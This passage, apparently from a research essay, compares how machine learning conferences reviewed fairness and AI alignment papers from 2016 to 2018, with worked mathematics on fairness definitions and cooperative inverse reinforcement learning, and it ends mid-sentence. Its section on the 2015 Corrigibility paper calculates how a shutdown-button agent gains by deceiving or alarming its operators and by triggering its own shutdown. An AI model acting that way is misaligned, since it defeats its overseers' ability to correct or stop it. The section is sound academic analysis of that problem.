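The complaints about missing experiments varied in strength. The reviewer of the safe interruption paper thought that some experiments, even synthetic ones, "would be nice". The fairness reviewer listed the lack of experiments first among the paper's weaknesses and named two other fairness papers that had them. The reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann objected most strongly, saying that the paper made strong claims about how irrationally people behave without involving a single person in a task, and offered "very little actual facts". A theorem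 about what an observer can infer doesn't strictly need human subjects, but the reviewer had read the paper as making a claim about people.

Reviewers criticised the experiments or the lack of them in 4 of the 15 fairness reviews and 5 of the 16 alignment reviews, but they didn't always ask for the same thing. A reviewer of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* wanted real data as evidence that the model worked in practice at all. One reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* accepted the toy problems as illustrations but wanted to see a realistic task in which a person supplied the reward. A reviewer of Kusner and colleagues' fairness paper wanted to know how accurate and fair the predictions would remain if the paper's causal assumptions were wrong. This request is more advanced because it assumes that a basic demonstration already exists.

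In some tests for the human-preferences paper, the authors replaced the human judge with a program that compared clips by the true reward. Agents trained on these comparisons sometimes did better than agents trained on the reward itself, although the comparisons contain less information. One reviewer thought this result looked suspiciously good. The authors suggested that the learned reward function was smoother, but the reviewer was not satisfied and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The supportive reviewer noticed a similar effect and offered a different explanation, that people may judge a clip partly by how promising the agent's position looks, which would give the agent useful hints along the way.

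The fairness reviews raised deeper objections about realism than the table suggests. A reviewer of Kusner and colleagues described a case their approach might not cover, in which customers avoid businesses owned by women, so those businesses default on loans more often even when the bank decides each loan without bias. The same reviewer worried about measurement error and data that systematically leave out some people. One reviewer of *Avoiding Discrimination* doubted that anyone could draw up a valid causal model of race or gender, since almost every variable may be connected to every other, but excused this because every competing method had at least one of the same limitations, if only implicitly. A second reviewer was "not convinced" that some of the definitions captured fairness, but had already found one of the paper's terms useful in discussions.

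Reviewers showed alignment papers some of the same leniency. One paper's theory of safe interruption applied only to agents that can list every situation in a table, and a reviewer pointed out that most applications need agents that generalise across situations they can't list. The method also required agents to tell each other about interruptions. Another reviewer noted that cars of different brands might not do this, but added that "one needs to start somewhere". The reviews therefore show no clear difference between the two fields in leniency about experiments and realism.

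### Clarity and the "concept paper"

One reviewer said the paper by Kusner and colleagues presented a "concept" rather than a particular technique. The reviewer thought it important but gave it only a "weak accept" because a paper that offers a concept "should be much clearer", and wanted examples first and the general formulation moved to the supplement. Another reviewer found the paper's three contributions (the definition, the algorithm and the experiments) progressively less convincing, but considered them sufficient together for acceptance.

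This is the closest example in the published reviews of a fairness paper being judged as conceptual work. Reviewers held the paper's conceptual character against it, so alignment authors were not the only ones to face that problem. But the reviewer also said that importance made up for some of the weakness. An alignment paper with the same fault would have needed a reviewer who already considered its problem important, and such reviewers seem to have been fewer.

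Armstrong and Mindermann's similar paper got mixed reviews. The reviewer who wanted experiments also found the paper "very high level", wasn't sure what its main claim was, and doubted that it could have much impact because it described problems without offering many solutions. Two reviewers of Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper liked its open questions. One counted the new issues it raised, including how firms might evade regulation, as "yet another strength", and the other was pleased by the number of follow-up questions and recommended a full oral presentation. The contrast is only partial, because the second reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper considered its quality, originality and significance excellent, and the third welcomed the "new avenues for research" it opened.

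Two alignment papers received higher scores after the authors replied to reviewers. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* feared "substantial confusion" at the core of the paper, because the notation in the main formula seemed to mix up the reward function the designer wrote with the one the designer wanted. The authors explained the notation, and the reviewer raised the score. The third reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann thought the proof depended on a strong assumption with a constant chosen to make it work, and also raised the score after an explanation. None of the 15 fairness reviews mentions a higher score after a reply. Since reviewers rarely changed their scores, the two cases may be chance. They may also result from looking only at accepted papers, where successful replies are more likely to turn up. But they show that some reviewers of alignment papers had objections that a page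 of explanation could resolve.

### How well the reviewers knew the subject

In 2016 NeurIPS published each reviewer's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 ("less confident") to 3 ("expert"). Of the six reviewers of the equal opportunity paper, two rated themselves expert, three confident and one less confident. All four reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chose the middle rating, confident.

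It is tempting to conclude that fairness papers reached specialists and alignment papers didn't. The numbers are too small for that. If chance alone had placed the two experts among the ten reviews, both would have landed on the fairness paper with probability

$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{10}{2}}=\frac{15}{45}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The average confidence is also almost the same, about 2.2 for the fairness paper and 2.0 for the alignment paper, but "expert" may not mean the same thing for both. By 2016 a researcher could be an expert on fairness in machine learning, whereas an expert on the alignment paper might have specialized in inverse reinforcement learning, game theory or the safety of advanced AI, and these were mostly different people.

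The fairness experts were not uniformly positive either. One wrote that the paper was excellent and that its definition seemed obvious in retrospect, "a sign of an excellent idea". This reviewer especially liked the incentive the definition created, since a lender that has to be fair gains by collecting better data on groups it understands poorly. The other expert was "a little torn", because the authors had ignored many competing methods and tested only a simple kind of classifier. The criticism of biased outcomes came from two reviewers with confidence ratings below expert, one confident and the other less confident.

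Two reviewers of the alignment paper discussed the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One thought the term belonged to games between opponents and did not suit a cooperative model. The other pointed out that a game can have several equilibria and asked why this was the right concept. Both points are sensible and come from game theory rather than alignment research.

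NeurIPS did not publish the ratings for the 2017 and 2018 papers, but a few reviewers described their own knowledge. One of the most enthusiastic reviewers of the safe interruption paper was "not an expert in this area". The most sceptical reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper said they were unfamiliar with research on human factors and psychology. That paper's third reviewer cited the earlier proof by its theorem number and clearly knew the alignment literature. This reviewer found more technical faults than the other two but still thought the central insight was important. Expertise seems to have made reviewers more exacting about details and more certain of the paper's value, but one or two reviewers are too few to generalize from.

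### Rejected papers at ICLR

Reviews of rejected papers would be more informative than these. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major machine learning conference, reviewed papers publicly on the website OpenReview and kept the reviews of many rejected papers online.

Lipton, Gao and colleagues (2016) submitted a safety paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, to ICLR in this period. They hoped to build an agent "that would never make catastrophic mistakes", and explained that deep reinforcement learning agents eventually forget their early experience and so repeat old disasters. The manuscript is marked as under review for ICLR 2017, which establishes that it was submitted but not what the reviewers decided. It's also one of the four workshop papers in Krakovna's list for 2016, where the Future of Life Institute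 placed it under safe exploration. At least one workshop paper was therefore also submitted to the main track of a leading conference, so the shortage of alignment papers there was not entirely due to people failing to submit.

The programmer shaohua0116 (2018), in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data*, collected 1,579 papers submitted to ICLR 2019 in 2018, with their review scores on a ten-point scale. The list, *ICLR2019 OpenReviewData*, includes a rejected paper on fairness and two rejected papers whose titles suggest a connection with alignment.

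| Rejected paper | Connection | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Learning of Additive Second-order Penalties with Applications to Fairness* | Fairness | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 |
| *Beyond Winning and Losing*, on modelling human motivations with inverse reinforcement learning | Possibly alignment | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 |
| *Multi-objective Value Iteration with Parameterized Threshold-based Safety Constraints* | Possibly alignment | 5, 5, 3 | 4.33 |

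An author's purpose is hard to infer from a title. Inverse reinforcement learning has many uses besides alignment, and work on safety constraints can be ordinary engineering. The ratings also come without reasons, so they don't show whether a reviewer disliked the subject or found a mistake in a proof.

All three papers had ratings typical of rejected submissions. ICLR accepted about 32 percent of submissions that year. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 statistics*, rejected papers averaged 4.76, with a standard deviation of 0.87, and accepted papers averaged 6.58. The fairness paper was close to the average for rejected papers, and the other two were about half a standard deviation below that average. ICLR accepted two of the 139 submissions with the same average rating as the fairness paper. The fairness paper averaged a third of a point more than the other two, which is equivalent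 to one reviewer rating it one point higher.

Using inverse reinforcement learning did not in itself hurt a paper's chances. ICLR accepted *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, which used it alongside imitation learning. The paper's scores of 6, 10 and 8 put it among the twenty highest-rated submissions.

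## Formal tractability and conceptual style

Reviewers mostly treated fairness papers as work on classification and alignment papers as work on reinforcement learning. One explanation for fairness's lead is that these standard subjects suited fairness better than they suited alignment. A problem is formally tractable for a field when researchers can state it in mathematical objects the field already uses, and can then prove or compute something about it. The explanation has three premises:

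1. Reviewers reward results stated in their field's own mathematical objects.
2. Researchers could state fairness problems in those objects.
3. Researchers could not state much of alignment in them.

If all three premises are true, reviewers would have accepted a larger share of fairness papers even if they considered the two subjects equally important. Fairness researchers would also have had more papers to submit, because familiar mathematics makes a paper easier to write and to judge. Evidence for the premises therefore can't distinguish reviewers' reluctance to accept alignment papers from a smaller supply of them.

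The conferences' instructions called for theory or experiments, which partly supports the premise about reviewers. They did not specify whether any theorem would be enough, or only one about familiar objects such as classifiers and reward functions.

### Fairness in one equation

Hardt, Price and Srebro defined equal opportunity using only three facts about each applicant: the group $G$, the decision $\hat{Y}$ (1 if the lender approves the loan) and the outcome $Y$ (1 if the applicant would repay). For two groups A and B, the definition is

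$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)$$

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of a group's repayers whom the lender approves. Equal opportunity puts no condition on the false positive rate, the share of a group's defaulters whom the lender approves. A stricter version, equalized odds, requires both rates to match across groups.

Suppose that a lender's classifier treats 200 applicants as follows.

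| Group | Repayers | Repayers approved | True positive rate | Defaulters | Defaulters approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 8 | 0.1 |

Applicants who would repay a loan are much less likely to get one if they are in group B than if they are in group A. The lender can fix this without retraining the classifier by approving each rejected member of group B with probability 0.6. Group B's true positive rate becomes $0.5+0.5\times0.6=0.8$, the same as group A's. But most of the rejected applicants in group B would default, so the group's false positive rate rises to $0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.64$. On average, the lender makes 6 more good loans and 43.2 more bad ones. With the payoffs from the earlier bank example, $300 gained on a repaid loan and $700 lost on a default, the change costs the lender $28,440.

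Cancelling each approval in group A with probability 0.375 would be far cheaper. It would cost $1,875 and lower group A's true positive rate to 0.5. This satisfies the definition equally well, although nobody in group B is better off.

For each of the two groups, the lender chooses two probabilities, the chance of approving someone the classifier approved and the chance of approving someone it rejected. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved that finding the probabilities that minimize expected loss while satisfying the fairness definition is a linear program, which ordinary software can solve. The method can be added to any existing classifier. If the lender also has a score for each applicant, it can lower group B's threshold and first approve the applicants most likely to repay, which normally lets in fewer defaulters than approving applicants at random.

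The definition also fitted machine learning's main aim of accurate prediction, because a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly always satisfies it. A rule requiring equal approval rates would forbid such a classifier whenever one group repays loans more often than another.

Other researchers could then build on the definition without adopting the original method. At ICML in July 2018, in the session *Society Impacts of Machine Learning 2*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues presented a general method that turns fair classification into a series of problems existing algorithms can solve. In these problems, some classification mistakes are penalized more heavily than others. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University list methods that change the data before training, add constraints during training or move thresholds afterwards. The next slide is headed "Paper Recipe". The heading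 seems apt, since a new combination of definition, stage and type of classifier gave a researcher the outline of a paper.

### The impossibility theorems

Exact definitions also let researchers prove that some kinds of fairness conflict. The conflict came up in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal justice. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company that made the score answered that the label meant the same thing for both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

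Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend. With FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates, her equation is equivalent to

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

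The equation follows from counting the people with a high-risk label in two ways, so it holds for every classifier. If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same PPV, their false positive rates and true positive rates can't both match. In Chouldechova's data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the score had the same PPV and true positive rate for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

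The lending example shows the same conflict. Before the random approvals, 80 percent of the approved applicants in group A and 56 percent of those in group B would repay. Afterwards the figure for group B is only 24 percent, so equal opportunity has made approval a much weaker sign of repayment in group B than in group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that are probabilities. The first, calibration, means that among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent reoffend. The other two require that the average score be the same in both groups for people who reoffend, and also for people who don't.

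The proof takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of those who reoffend and $y$ the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its rate of reoffending, so $px+(1-p)y=p$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,y=p\,(1-x)$$

If both groups have the same $x$ and $y$, either $x=1$ and $y=0$, so the score predicts everybody perfectly, or $p/(1-p)$ equals $y/(1-x)$ in both groups, so the groups reoffend at the same rate. Outside these two cases, no score can meet all three conditions, whether an algorithm or a judge assigns it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

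Chouldechova mentioned a third team that had reached her conclusion at about the same time. Several teams probably found these conflicts so quickly because the definitions of fairness were simple. That simplicity also let reviewers check the results without first deciding which kind of fairness was right.

### How much of fairness the definitions captured

Fairness did not begin as a mathematical subject. The organisers of the 2014 workshop asked in their call on the NIPS website, "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" Researchers had already proposed some definitions, but the organisers were still looking for suitable ones. Two years later, Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed one of the best-known definitions, showed the limits of such definitions. They proved that two situations can look identical to any test based only on groups, predictions and outcomes, even though people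 might judge one fair and the other unfair. Chouldechova, who proposed another, wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connected equal opportunity to older philosophical objections, such as that equality of opportunity doesn't help people who never apply because their circumstances have stunted their ambitions. *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017) asked whether it is fair to build a given system at all, such as one that classifies people's mental health. Building a classifier could be wrong even if it made equally few mistakes about every group.

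The premise about fairness therefore holds for only part of the subject. Researchers could state some fairness problems in machine learning terms, and they were willing to publish definitions they knew were incomplete.

### Alignment as a game with a hidden reward

Alignment had its own formal definition by 2016, so the premise about alignment can't be true of the whole field. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". It is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step both see the state of the world, both act and both see what the other did. The full definition is

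$$M=\langle S,\{A^{H},A^{R}\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, and $A^{H}$ and $A^{R}$ are the actions open to each player. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of $\theta$, and $R$ is the reward function. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. Almost all of this was standard in reinforcement learning, and the main change was that only one player knows $\theta$.

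In the paper's example, a human chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, with every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumed the human was working alone would infer only that $\theta$ is above one half and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands this as a sign of near indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does best by teaching the robot, and a method that assumes people simply do a task as well as they can will misinterpret this behaviour.

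Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard, and in the general case the time needed can grow doubly exponentially. But in this game the human's only private knowledge is $\theta$, so the two players can be replaced by a coordinator who sees everything that both of them see but doesn't know $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two paperclips if $\theta$ is above 0.55". A problem with one decision-maker who can't see part of the situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and planning researchers already had algorithms for it. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of $\theta$, so there are only $|S|\times|\Theta|$ of them.

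The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has to choose among $|A^{H}|^{|\Theta|}$ rules for the human, as *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. With three actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are already $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that exact solutions are hard to find in practice but presents the model as a useful theoretical tool. Within two years, other papers were treating an alignment problem as an ordinary planning problem and improving the algorithms for it, much as fairness researchers did with equal opportunity.

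### Corrigibility

The game assumes that its designers have correctly listed the possible reward functions and described how human behaviour reveals the right one. Some alignment researchers worried most about the case where the designers get this wrong and need to correct the machine. Three of them, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the theory of advanced AI, wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist.

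They argued that giving the agent uncertainty about its goal doesn't solve the problem. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent may discover that drugs satisfy people, start drugging them, and resist anyone who tried to stop it by switching it off. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

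"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case in which an agent has a shutdown button. The paper looks for a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for the agent, that meets five requirements. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. Any new machines or programs it builds should obey the button too. In all other respects, it should pursue its normal goal.

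The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and to reward it for shutting down after that. Whether this works depends on the size of the reward. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility if it keeps running, and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody will press the button. By giving up 10 units of its normal goal to deceive its operators, it can cut that chance to 10 percent. If the reward for shutting down is zero, the agent expects $0.5\times100=50$ units from honesty and $0.9\times90=81$ from deception. If the reward is 200, it expects $0.5\times100+0.5\times200=150$ from honesty, but it can get $0.1\times90+0.9\times200=189$ by giving up the same 10 units to alarm its operators and raise the chance of a press to 90 percent.

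Soares and colleagues then examined a correction based on an idea of Armstrong's. It adds just enough utility after a shutdown that the agent expects the same total whether or not anybody presses the button. They proved that the agent then has no reason to sacrifice any utility to change the probability of a shutdown, but the correction violates other requirements. An agent writing software for construction machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because the added utility offsets any harm they do after a shutdown.

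The agent also has an incentive to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 units. But it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 units, and the agent is compensated with the same 10 if it is shut down. It therefore builds the arm, although it was not supposed to cause its own shutdown.

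*Corrigibility* contains six theorems, but it differs from the fairness papers in what could be proved. Kleinberg and colleagues had three exact conditions, so they could show that no score meets all of them. Soares and colleagues could show that particular proposals failed, but they had no exact statement of what success would be. They couldn't say how much trouble an agent should take to keep its shutdown button working, or what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They left the problem "wide-open" and suspected that solving it might require something other than a utility function. MIRI's research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* likewise judged that existing tools in AI were "not up to the task".

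Fairness researchers could publish partial solutions more comfortably because a lending rule that meets one sensible condition may still be better than the rule it replaces. Soares and colleagues feared that a very capable agent would exploit any remaining gap, so they saw a proposal that met four out of five requirements as a failure. This gave them less reason to write papers announcing a working method, which is what reviewers generally want.

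*Corrigibility* appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics in January 2015, and there's no evidence that it was ever submitted to NeurIPS or ICML. Armstrong, one of its coauthors, did publish an alignment theorem at NeurIPS in 2018, in a paper with Mindermann on reward functions and planning. Carey and Everitt later published formal work on corrigibility, *Human Control* (2023), at a peer-reviewed conference on uncertainty in AI. The premise that alignment was hard to formalise is better understood as a claim about what researchers had formalised by 2018 than about what they could ever formalise.

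### "Logical Induction": formal but foreign

MIRI's best-known mathematical result helps show whether formality alone was enough for reviewers to accept alignment research. It concerns doubt about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory can't describe. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a perfect reasoner should be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but real reasoners have to guess until they have done the calculation.

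*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares a reasoner's beliefs to prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading program can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing shares at 30 cents for claims that particular distant digits of π are 7, a program could make money by selling them, since only about one in ten of the claims is true. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents. The paper proves that a program can meet this condition, and that ten other properties of good reasoning, many of them already proposed by philosophers and logicians, follow from it.

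The full paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), presents the result as a step towards models of agents that reason about themselves with limited computing power. It compares the algorithm with an ideal theory of prediction that no computer can run, rather than with practical methods. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) called the algorithm computable "though inefficient". A machine learning reviewer would have found no dataset, trained model or reward function in *Logical Induction*, and most of its predecessors were in logic and the philosophy of probability.

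MIRI released the full paper itself in September 2016, and the shorter version appeared the next year at the 16th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (MIRI 2017). Another formal MIRI paper, on computer-checked proofs, appeared at a conference on interactive theorem proving in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Both conferences suited their papers, so the choice of venue need not mean that machine learning reviewers had rejected them. But the two cases show that an alignment researcher could publish rigorous, peer-reviewed mathematics without adding to the count of alignment papers at NeurIPS.

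### Fairness without the mathematics

If style influenced reviewers, fairness work that argued in words rather than mathematics should also have had trouble reaching the main tracks. Sociotechnical criticism is a good comparison because it shares fairness research's subject but not its mathematics. It treats a decision system as the software together with the people and institutions that use it.

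Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argued that researchers had begun to confuse satisfying a metric with being fair. Metrics such as equal opportunity compare groups and don't measure what each person is owed. COMPAS made many mistakes about both black and white defendants, which would be a serious fault even if the mistakes were equally common. The lender who cancels loans in group A to match group B is another example. Green and Hu also objected to the claim that the theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Chouldechova show fairness to be impossible. The theorems show that a few particular statistics can't all be perfectly balanced at once, and people still have to decide what matters most in each case.

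Their paper appeared at an ICML 2018 workshop, Machine Learning: The Debates. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) made the related argument that computer scientists go wrong when they define fairness for a piece of software in isolation. It named five "traps", including the Formalism Trap, and appeared at the second FAT\* conference, in January 2019. The first FAT\* conference had already covered more than machine learning, as Benthall explained in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (2018).

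NeurIPS did include such views outside its main track. In December 2018, Kohli, Kroll and Mulligan gave a session on common mistakes in studying the human side of machine learning. According to Packt Hub (2018), one lesson was that researchers should "help negotiate values, not simply define them". At a workshop the same week, Holstein (2018) gave the talk *Opportunities for machine learning research to support fairness in industry practice*.

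ICML held a public debate in July 2018 on whether fairness is a technical question. The motion was that the machine learning community "cannot reduce fairness to a technical question" and should adopt an agenda of "broad institutional change". The opposing side argued that researchers can and should treat fairness as a technical question. MIT's *ethics of AI*, an undated blog post, puts the audience at a few hundred people. The debate was probably part of the workshop where Green and Hu presented. IJCAI (2018), a conference held alongside ICML, listed that workshop for 15 July.

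The blogger had thought the motion obvious and was surprised by how controversial it was. The discussion centred on causal inference, statistical measures and impossibility theorems, so even people debating the limits of the mathematics relied on it. There seems to be no record of a vote. Still, the debate shows that many researchers cared about the sociotechnical criticism and that some openly defended the technical approach. It doesn't show that anyone had rejected a paper for taking the other view.

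### Does style predict venue better than topic?

The clearest cases from both fields allow a rough comparison.

| Work | Topic | Main contribution | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt, Price and Srebro | Fairness | Definition and algorithm for classifiers | NeurIPS 2016, main track |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Fairness | Method using standard classification | ICML 2018, main track |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Alignment | Game and theorems in reinforcement learning | NeurIPS 2016, main track |
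| Armstrong and Mindermann | Alignment | Theorems about reward functions | NeurIPS 2018, main track |
| Green and Hu | Fairness | Argument | ICML 2018, workshop |
| Selbst and colleagues | Fairness | Argument | FAT* 2019 |
| Soares and colleagues | Alignment | Requirements and failed proposals | AI and ethics workshop, 2015 |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Alignment | Theorems in logic and probability | Conference on rationality and knowledge, 2017 |

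Style predicts the venue in all eight cases, but topic doesn't, since each field has two papers in a main track and two elsewhere. These cases were chosen for their sharp contrast, so they can't show how often this pattern holds. The authors also chose where to submit. Selbst and colleagues wrote for readers in law and social science as well as computer science, and FAT* had plenty of both.

Krakovna's lists of safety highlights are a slightly better test because she compiled them for another purpose. All six main-track papers in her lists for 2016 and 2017 used reinforcement learning, but the workshop paper that Lipton and colleagues also submitted to ICLR used it too. Writing in the field's own terms seems to have been nearly necessary for the main track, but it was not sufficient.

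In 2018, ICML gave a best paper award to Liu and colleagues for a paper that modelled the later effects of a lending rule. This is further evidence that style mattered within fairness research, since the committee was evidently willing to reward a concern about social consequences once it was expressed as a mathematical model. Green and Hu, who criticised much of the field, cited the model as a promising direction.

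Style explains which papers entered the main tracks better than it explains the gap between the fields. Reviewers who rejected purely verbal arguments on either subject would still have accepted fairness research more readily if a larger share of fairness researchers wrote technical papers. That seems likely, because equal opportunity could be applied to almost any classifier, whereas alignment researchers often had to invent a new model before they could prove anything, but nobody has counted the papers of each kind. Style also can't explain why a reviewer of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was at least as formal as the equal opportunity paper, still needed persuading that its problem was important.

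## Datasets and experiments

A machine learning paper that didn't rest on a theorem needed an experiment. The experiment usually compared a new method with an existing one, called a baseline, on a task that other researchers already knew, and reported a number on which the new method did better. The known task let reviewers judge the number, since an error rate of 5 percent means little on data nobody else has used. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) credited two image collections, MNIST and ImageNet, with a large effect on progress in supervised learning, and collections of games with spurring reinforcement learning.

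Fairness researchers could download ready-made tasks, while alignment researchers often had to build their own. This could have made fairness papers quicker to write and reviewers more willing to accept them.

### Real records for fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro tested their definitions on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which they call FICO scores after the best-known American brand. The scores run from 300 to 850, and people counted as defaulters if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers imagined a lender who profits only from people with at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, and calculated what share of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each rule.

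| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

In "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2 percent of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what equal approval rates cost. The calculation required only summary statistics for four racial groups and no model training.

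Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict each student's average first-year grade. One baseline used all the data, including race and sex. The other left out race and sex but kept earlier grades and the entrance exam score. The researchers believed that social factors linked to race and sex had biased those grades and scores, so their two fair predictors didn't use them directly. The first used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, which they assumed was independent of race and sex. The second used the part of the earlier grades and exam score that race and sex couldn't predict. The baselines had typical errors of 0.873 and 0.894, and the fair predictors 0.929 and 0.918. The fair predictors' errors were thus 5 to 6 percent higher than the best baseline's.

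Since accuracy got worse, the paper also had to show that fairness improved. The records weren't enough for this, because nobody knows what grades a student would have had as a member of another race. The paper therefore tested fairness by simulation. It assumed that its causal model was true, fitted it to the survey and used it to generate versions of the students with a different race or sex. The baselines' predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex did.

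Two other datasets, COMPAS and Adult, became more common. The COMPAS data cover defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 who received a COMPAS risk score (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). The Adult dataset describes 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced its use in fairness research back to 2009, when it appealed to researchers partly because it recorded sensitive attributes such as race and sex.

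*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina et al., 2022) surveyed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021, of which 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 17 used the law-school data. Because the survey covers seven conferences, many workshops and years after 2018, it describes the habits of the field rather than what NeurIPS and ICML accepted from 2016 to 2018. But it shows that testing a new fairness method required little, since a researcher could run it on the same records as an earlier method and report both results.

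### Alignment experiments in small worlds

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on a small navigation grid. The grid contained 3 or 10 special points that made nearby squares more or less rewarding, and only the human knew the points' values. During the first half of the game, the human steered and the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and moved on its own.

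The "human" was also a program. In one condition it collected as much reward as it could, which is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do. In the other it tried to teach, by choosing the path $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^{2}$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much of the path lies near each special point and $\theta$ contains the points' values, so the first term is the reward. $\phi_\theta$ is the pattern of visits that the robot would expect from somebody with those values, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to match it. In the paper's example, the reward-maximising program goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns about little else, whereas the teaching program visits both good areas.

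"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the robot on 500 randomly drawn sets of values and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimates instead of the true values. The robot did better on this and two other measures after watching the teaching program (p < 0.0001). It learned best when it expected a good but imperfect teacher. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of values that predict the same path.

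This experiment measured an improvement over a baseline. But it compared two simulated teachers only with each other, so a reviewer couldn't compare the result with an earlier score, and it didn't show that real people teach this way.

*Inverse Reward Design* used a grid called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also contained lava. To infer the intended reward function, $w^{*}$, from the written one, $\tilde{w}$, the method assumes that

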